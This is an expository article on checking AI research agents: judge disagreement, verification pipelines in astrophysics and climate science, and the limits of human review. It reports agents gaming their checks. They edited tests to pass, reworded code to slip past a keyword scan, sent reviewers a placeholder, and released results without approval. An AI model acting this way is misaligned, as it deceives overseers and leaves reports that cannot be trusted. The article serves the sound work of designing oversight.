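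Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against relying on language models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. They cite 2024 work by Jie Huang and colleagues, who tested models that are now several generations old. Current models reason at much greater length before they answer, and this helps, since agents gave more wrong answers when Kaynar and colleagues stopped them from reasoning in writing.

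Agents often notice a flaw but still report the conclusion unchanged, so a self-check is more useful if failing it can stop the report. If the model only writes a comment about the problem, readers may never see it.

### When two judges disagree

A second model at least has different weights. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by regrading 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open research problems. The official judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the new judge was an Anthropic model with the same instructions and checklist. The table shows how many papers passed the integrity check.

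| | Anthropic judge passes | Anthropic judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra passes | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra fails | 7 | 17 |

Of the 30 papers, the Anthropic judge passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed six. They agreed on 22, but two judges passing 12 and six papers at random would agree on about 17. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because each judge gave the same verdict on at least 93% of the criteria when it regraded a paper. Repeating one judge's assessment is therefore a poor way to predict whether another judge would agree.

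Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have people settle the 438 individual verdicts on which the judges differed, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which could explain some of their disagreement.

### Do models favour their own work?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. The regrading can test whether this bias affects integrity checks, because both judges assessed agents from both companies. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that the papers failed.

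| Maker of the agent | Papers | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by the Anthropic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The Anthropic judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents in percentage points, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. It was most lenient towards OpenAI's agents in proportional terms, reducing their failure count by almost two-thirds, compared with about half for Anthropic's agents. The evidence for self-preference is therefore weak. The Anthropic judge also rated OpenAI's agents best, so GPT-6 Astra's bias towards its own company cannot be the whole reason for their lead.

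A judge from another company is still a sensible precaution, because models from one company may miss the same errors. But independence does not make up for a lack of ability. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Song (2026), who found that a reviewer's capability matters as much as its independence.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can see. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an experiment by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) in which a model looked for methodological flaws that the researchers had planted. The model was right 55% of the time when it had only the paper, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 82%.

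### People check the judges' accusations

Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, measured how often a model is right when it flags a hallucination. YouRA is a research agent that keeps its hypotheses, results and failures in structured files instead of relying on the conversation so far. The researchers compared it with two other agents on ten machine-learning tasks. Four judge models flagged possible hallucinations in the agents' papers, and three people then examined 270 of the flags.

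| Type of flag | Flags examined | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Method that the code did not carry out | 102 | 90.2% |
| Faked experimental results | 85 | 75.3% |
| Mathematical errors | 21 | 71.4% |
| Non-existent or incorrect citations | 62 | 51.6% |
| All | 270 | 75.2% |

The judges were good at finding mismatches between the described method and the code, where they could compare two texts. When they flagged a citation, they were wrong almost half the time. One likely reason is that they had to rely on memory to decide whether a paper exists, and their memory is as limited as that of the model that wrote the reference and may not cover recent work. Checking a bibliographic database would settle most of these cases.

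The people did not always agree either. A fourth person checked 90 of the decisions and agreed with 69. Woo and colleagues examined only passages that the judges had flagged, so they could not count the hallucinations that all four judges missed.

The researchers used the confirmation rates to correct the flag totals, which gave 317 for YouRA, 429 for MLR-Agent and 298 for AI Scientist V2. YouRA's structured records may have helped it get a lower total than MLR-Agent, but they gave it no clear advantage over AI Scientist V2 on this measure.

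### An astrophysics pipeline that tests its own tools

Complete pipelines combine such judges with checks that ordinary software can enforce. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, describes one that analyses data from IXPE, a satellite that measures X-ray polarisation. Some of its agents search the literature and others analyse the data. If the analysis requires a tool that does not exist, a coding agent writes it.

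The pipeline controls which numbers can enter a report. A program accepts a number only if one of these conditions holds:

- The number appears in the recorded output of an approved tool.
- It appears in the researcher's original request.
- The report gives its location in a cited paper.

Numbers from web pages, improvised commands, failed tool calls or synthetic data do not count, and neither does anything calculated from a failed call or synthetic data. The pipeline logs every run and attaches to each output a record of the tool and data that produced it, including any earlier outputs it depends on, so a person can retrace the whole calculation.

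A new tool has to pass several checks before the agents can use it:

1. Automatic tests must pass, and must give the same outcome when the pipeline repeats them. For a scientific tool, one test has to run it twice on real data and compare the outputs.
2. A scan rejects code with placeholder functions or any of 35 suspicious phrases, such as "dummy data" and "for now". It reports random-number generators and long lists of typed-in values to the reviewer.
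3. A model from a different company reads the code and judges whether the tests are adequate.

The coding agent normally has five attempts. A person later decides whether to move the tool to a trusted collection, but the agents can use it before then. A published number could therefore come from a tool that no person has read.

Agents sometimes get around a check instead of satisfying it. Zhou cites an experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) in which the tests contradicted the task, so a correct program would fail them. The strongest model still passed the tests in 54% of the tasks, for example by editing the tests. Zhou's pipeline keeps the code for its checks where the agents cannot reach it.

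### What the astrophysics checks caught and missed

To measure the checks, Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools and also submitted 69 sound changes.

| | Planted defects | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 65 | 69 |
| Stopped by the automatic checks | 18 | 0 |
| Stopped by the model reviewer | 46 | 40 |
| Accepted | 1 | 29 |

The model reviewer caught all 15 wrong results that the tools' own tests had missed, such as an angle with its sign reversed, while the automatic checks caught none. But the reviewer also rejected 58% of the sound changes, usually on the grounds that their tests were incomplete. Zhou notes that many of these objections identified real weaknesses.

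These rates mean that an approval is much more informative than a rejection. If one in ten tools that reach the reviewer were defective, only about one in six rejected tools would be defective, while more than 99% of approved tools would be sound. The true figures could be worse if natural defects are harder to spot than planted ones.

The choice of reviewer makes a large difference. Zhou tried eight models, which caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes.

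In a test on published data about the black hole Cygnus X-1, the pipeline ran for seven hours and cost $55. All 14 results fell within three standard errors of the published values, but all ten results for polarisation strength were lower than the published ones. The pipeline reported this pattern but did not find its cause. A related project traced the pattern to the way the analysis weighted individual X-rays. Checking each number separately against a generous tolerance would have missed it.

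Other errors also passed the checks. In a survey of black holes, the pipeline found a very strong correlation between polarisation and the "hardness" of the X-rays. It did not detect that gas had absorbed much of the light from one source, which made that source look harder than it was and contributed to the correlation. In another case, the lead agent told the coder that a test must never generate data, then wrote a test that generated data. The scan rejected the word "synthetic", so the coder reworded the text without changing what the code did, and the reviewer approved it.

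The pipeline handled missing results well. Its instructions state that reporting a failure carries no penalty. In one run with weaker models, an agent calculated two values with an improvised command because no approved tool could calculate them. The calculation lacked a necessary correction, and the final report listed both values as "not measured".

### Rules for agents that analyse climate data

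*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system for climate research. The main agent searches about 6,600 papers, downloads the output of climate models and writes code to analyse it. Before the code runs, a program checks it for mistakes. The program blocks some, such as using an image-processing filter, which ignores the real distance between points, to measure how sharply temperature changes across a map. It only warns about others, such as a global average that gives too much weight to the poles.

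After each step, the software prints the minimum, mean, maximum and dimensions of the results. It sends these figures, the code and the charts to two reviewer models from different companies, which can accept the work, ask for changes or reject it. It also saves the whole session.

This review corrected a serious mistake in a study of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. The agent had compared climate models with observations year by year. These models generate their own El Niño events, which need not fall in the same years as the real ones, so the comparison penalised good models for chance differences in timing. After a reviewer objected, the agent compared the overall range of variation instead.

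The reviewers also introduced errors. They sometimes invented physical rules, and when both made the same false criticism, the main agent changed correct code. Pantiukhin and colleagues had told the agent to reject any criticism that contradicted the printed figures, but this instruction did not always work. They suggest requiring reviewers to supply evidence that others can check, such as a calculation or a page of documentation.

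The agent could also ignore the review. In four of the seven demonstration studies, it acknowledged a request for changes but never submitted the corrected code for another review. In a fifth, it sent the reviewers a placeholder instead of its real code, received two rejections and then went straight to its final answer. The calculations in that study had run earlier, so the published numbers were not invented. But five of the seven studies finished without the approval the process was supposed to require. The software should block the release of a result until the reviewers have accepted the final version.

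One mistake reached the projections of global temperature. The agent was supposed to use the five climate models that best matched past temperatures, but it included one that ranked seventh. A short program that sorted the scores would have prevented this.

Kuznetsov and colleagues, who include several of the system's developers, drew general rules from this experience. They propose that each dataset should carry machine-readable instructions, including its units, known faults and what it may be compared with. In one incident they describe, an agent subtracted past temperatures in one kind of dataset from future temperatures in another and reported the difference as climate change. Both datasets were correct, but the difference included a bias between them. Such instructions could have ruled out the comparison in advance.

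They also want every download to come with a list of what the agent requested, what it received and what is missing. One of their systems had saved a file with data for June to August and later supplied it when asked for the whole year, without showing which months it covered.

They have not tested the full set of rules they propose, but they cite some evidence for one part of it. In an evaluation by Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), models either wrote their own code or used a set of validated tools for seven hydrology tasks. With the tools, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%.

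### The limits of human review

Both research groups leave the final decision to people, whose time is limited. The papers from *Into the Unknown* that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed contain about 147 numbers each. If an automatic checker certified a quarter of them and a person spent three minutes on each of the rest, checking one paper would take more than five hours. The person would be checking only where the numbers came from, not whether the experiments were sound. Agents can produce papers faster than anyone could review them at that rate.

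Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research on automation showing that users rely too heavily on systems that seem capable, and that they may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A reader might therefore accept a misattributed number, or throw out a sound analysis because of one visible error.

Polished output makes mistakes harder to see. In the hydrology evaluation, one agent left out a weighting that the calculation required. Its chart looked professional and its values were within a few per cent of the correct ones, so a visual check would have missed the error. For about 14 months, one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' own systems answered questions about places in the Western Hemisphere with temperatures from the wrong continent. The temperatures were plausible and nothing crashed.

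An automatic check can make human review worse. Suppose a model misses 10% of errors and a person working alone misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, 3% of errors get past both. But if the person approves whatever the model has approved, 10% get through and the human review adds nothing. To reduce this risk, the person can record a judgement before seeing the model's result. The review can also be tested by planting a few known errors, as Zhou did with the tools, and counting how many the person finds.

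People are still valuable because they know things that aren't in the files. A person found that a trusted, human-written piece of code in the astrophysics toolkit was dropping the data from one of the satellite's three detectors. In the hospital, a nurse could explain at once that the staff mostly called patients who had short stays.

### A staged pipeline for the hospital

The hospital could combine these methods in the following order, with the cheapest checks near the start. The costs are rough estimates.

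| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the agent's table and plan with the database | Missing rows, or a plan to adjust for smoking when there is no such column | Wrong values in a complete table | Seconds, once someone has written the program |
| 2. Look up every citation and read the abstract | The non-existent 2019 trial | A real paper whose details the agent misreports | A few minutes per citation |
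| 3. Scan the code, delete its results and run it again from the original file | An invented smoking column, or results typed in by hand | Code that runs properly but uses the wrong method | One extra run |
| 4. Trace each number to a labelled result | The odds ratio of 0.48, and probably the 21% reported for the wrong group | A correctly labelled rate that the code miscalculated | Little, if the agent saves its results with clear labels |
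| 5. Have a model from another company read the code and logs | Code that counts a three-day stay as a long one | A mistaken assumption that both models share | A few dollars, plus time spent on false alarms |
| 6. Shuffle the calls among patients with similar stays and repeat the analysis | The claim that calls prevent readmissions | An unrecorded difference between the patients | Ten or more extra runs |
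| 7. Ask a nurse and a statistician to read the conclusions beside the results | A misunderstanding of how the ward works, or an answer to the wrong question | A plausible number that passed the earlier checks | An hour or more of skilled time |
| 8. Run a trial that assigns calls at random | A false causal claim, even if the real cause is unrecorded | Whether calls would work in other hospitals | About 500 patients and several months |

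A trial would need 500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 25% to 15%. The hospital's existing table has 200 patients, which would be too few even if the nurses had chosen at random whom to call.

The first three checks have definite answers, so a failure in any of them should stop the run automatically. A person should review any number that the fourth check cannot trace and any objection from the second model, since many of these will be false alarms. The agent should have no access to the checks' code, and any change it makes in response to an objection should go through all the checks again. It should also be allowed to finish without a result, for example by using the status line that reduced fabrication after tool failures.

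Nobody has tested this exact combination, so the hospital should test it with planted errors before relying on it. How much verification is needed depends on the decision. The first five checks and a quick reading may be enough for an internal summary of readmission rates. If the hospital is considering hiring nurses to make the calls, the trial may be worth running, because it could cost less than several years of salaries for a service that does not work.
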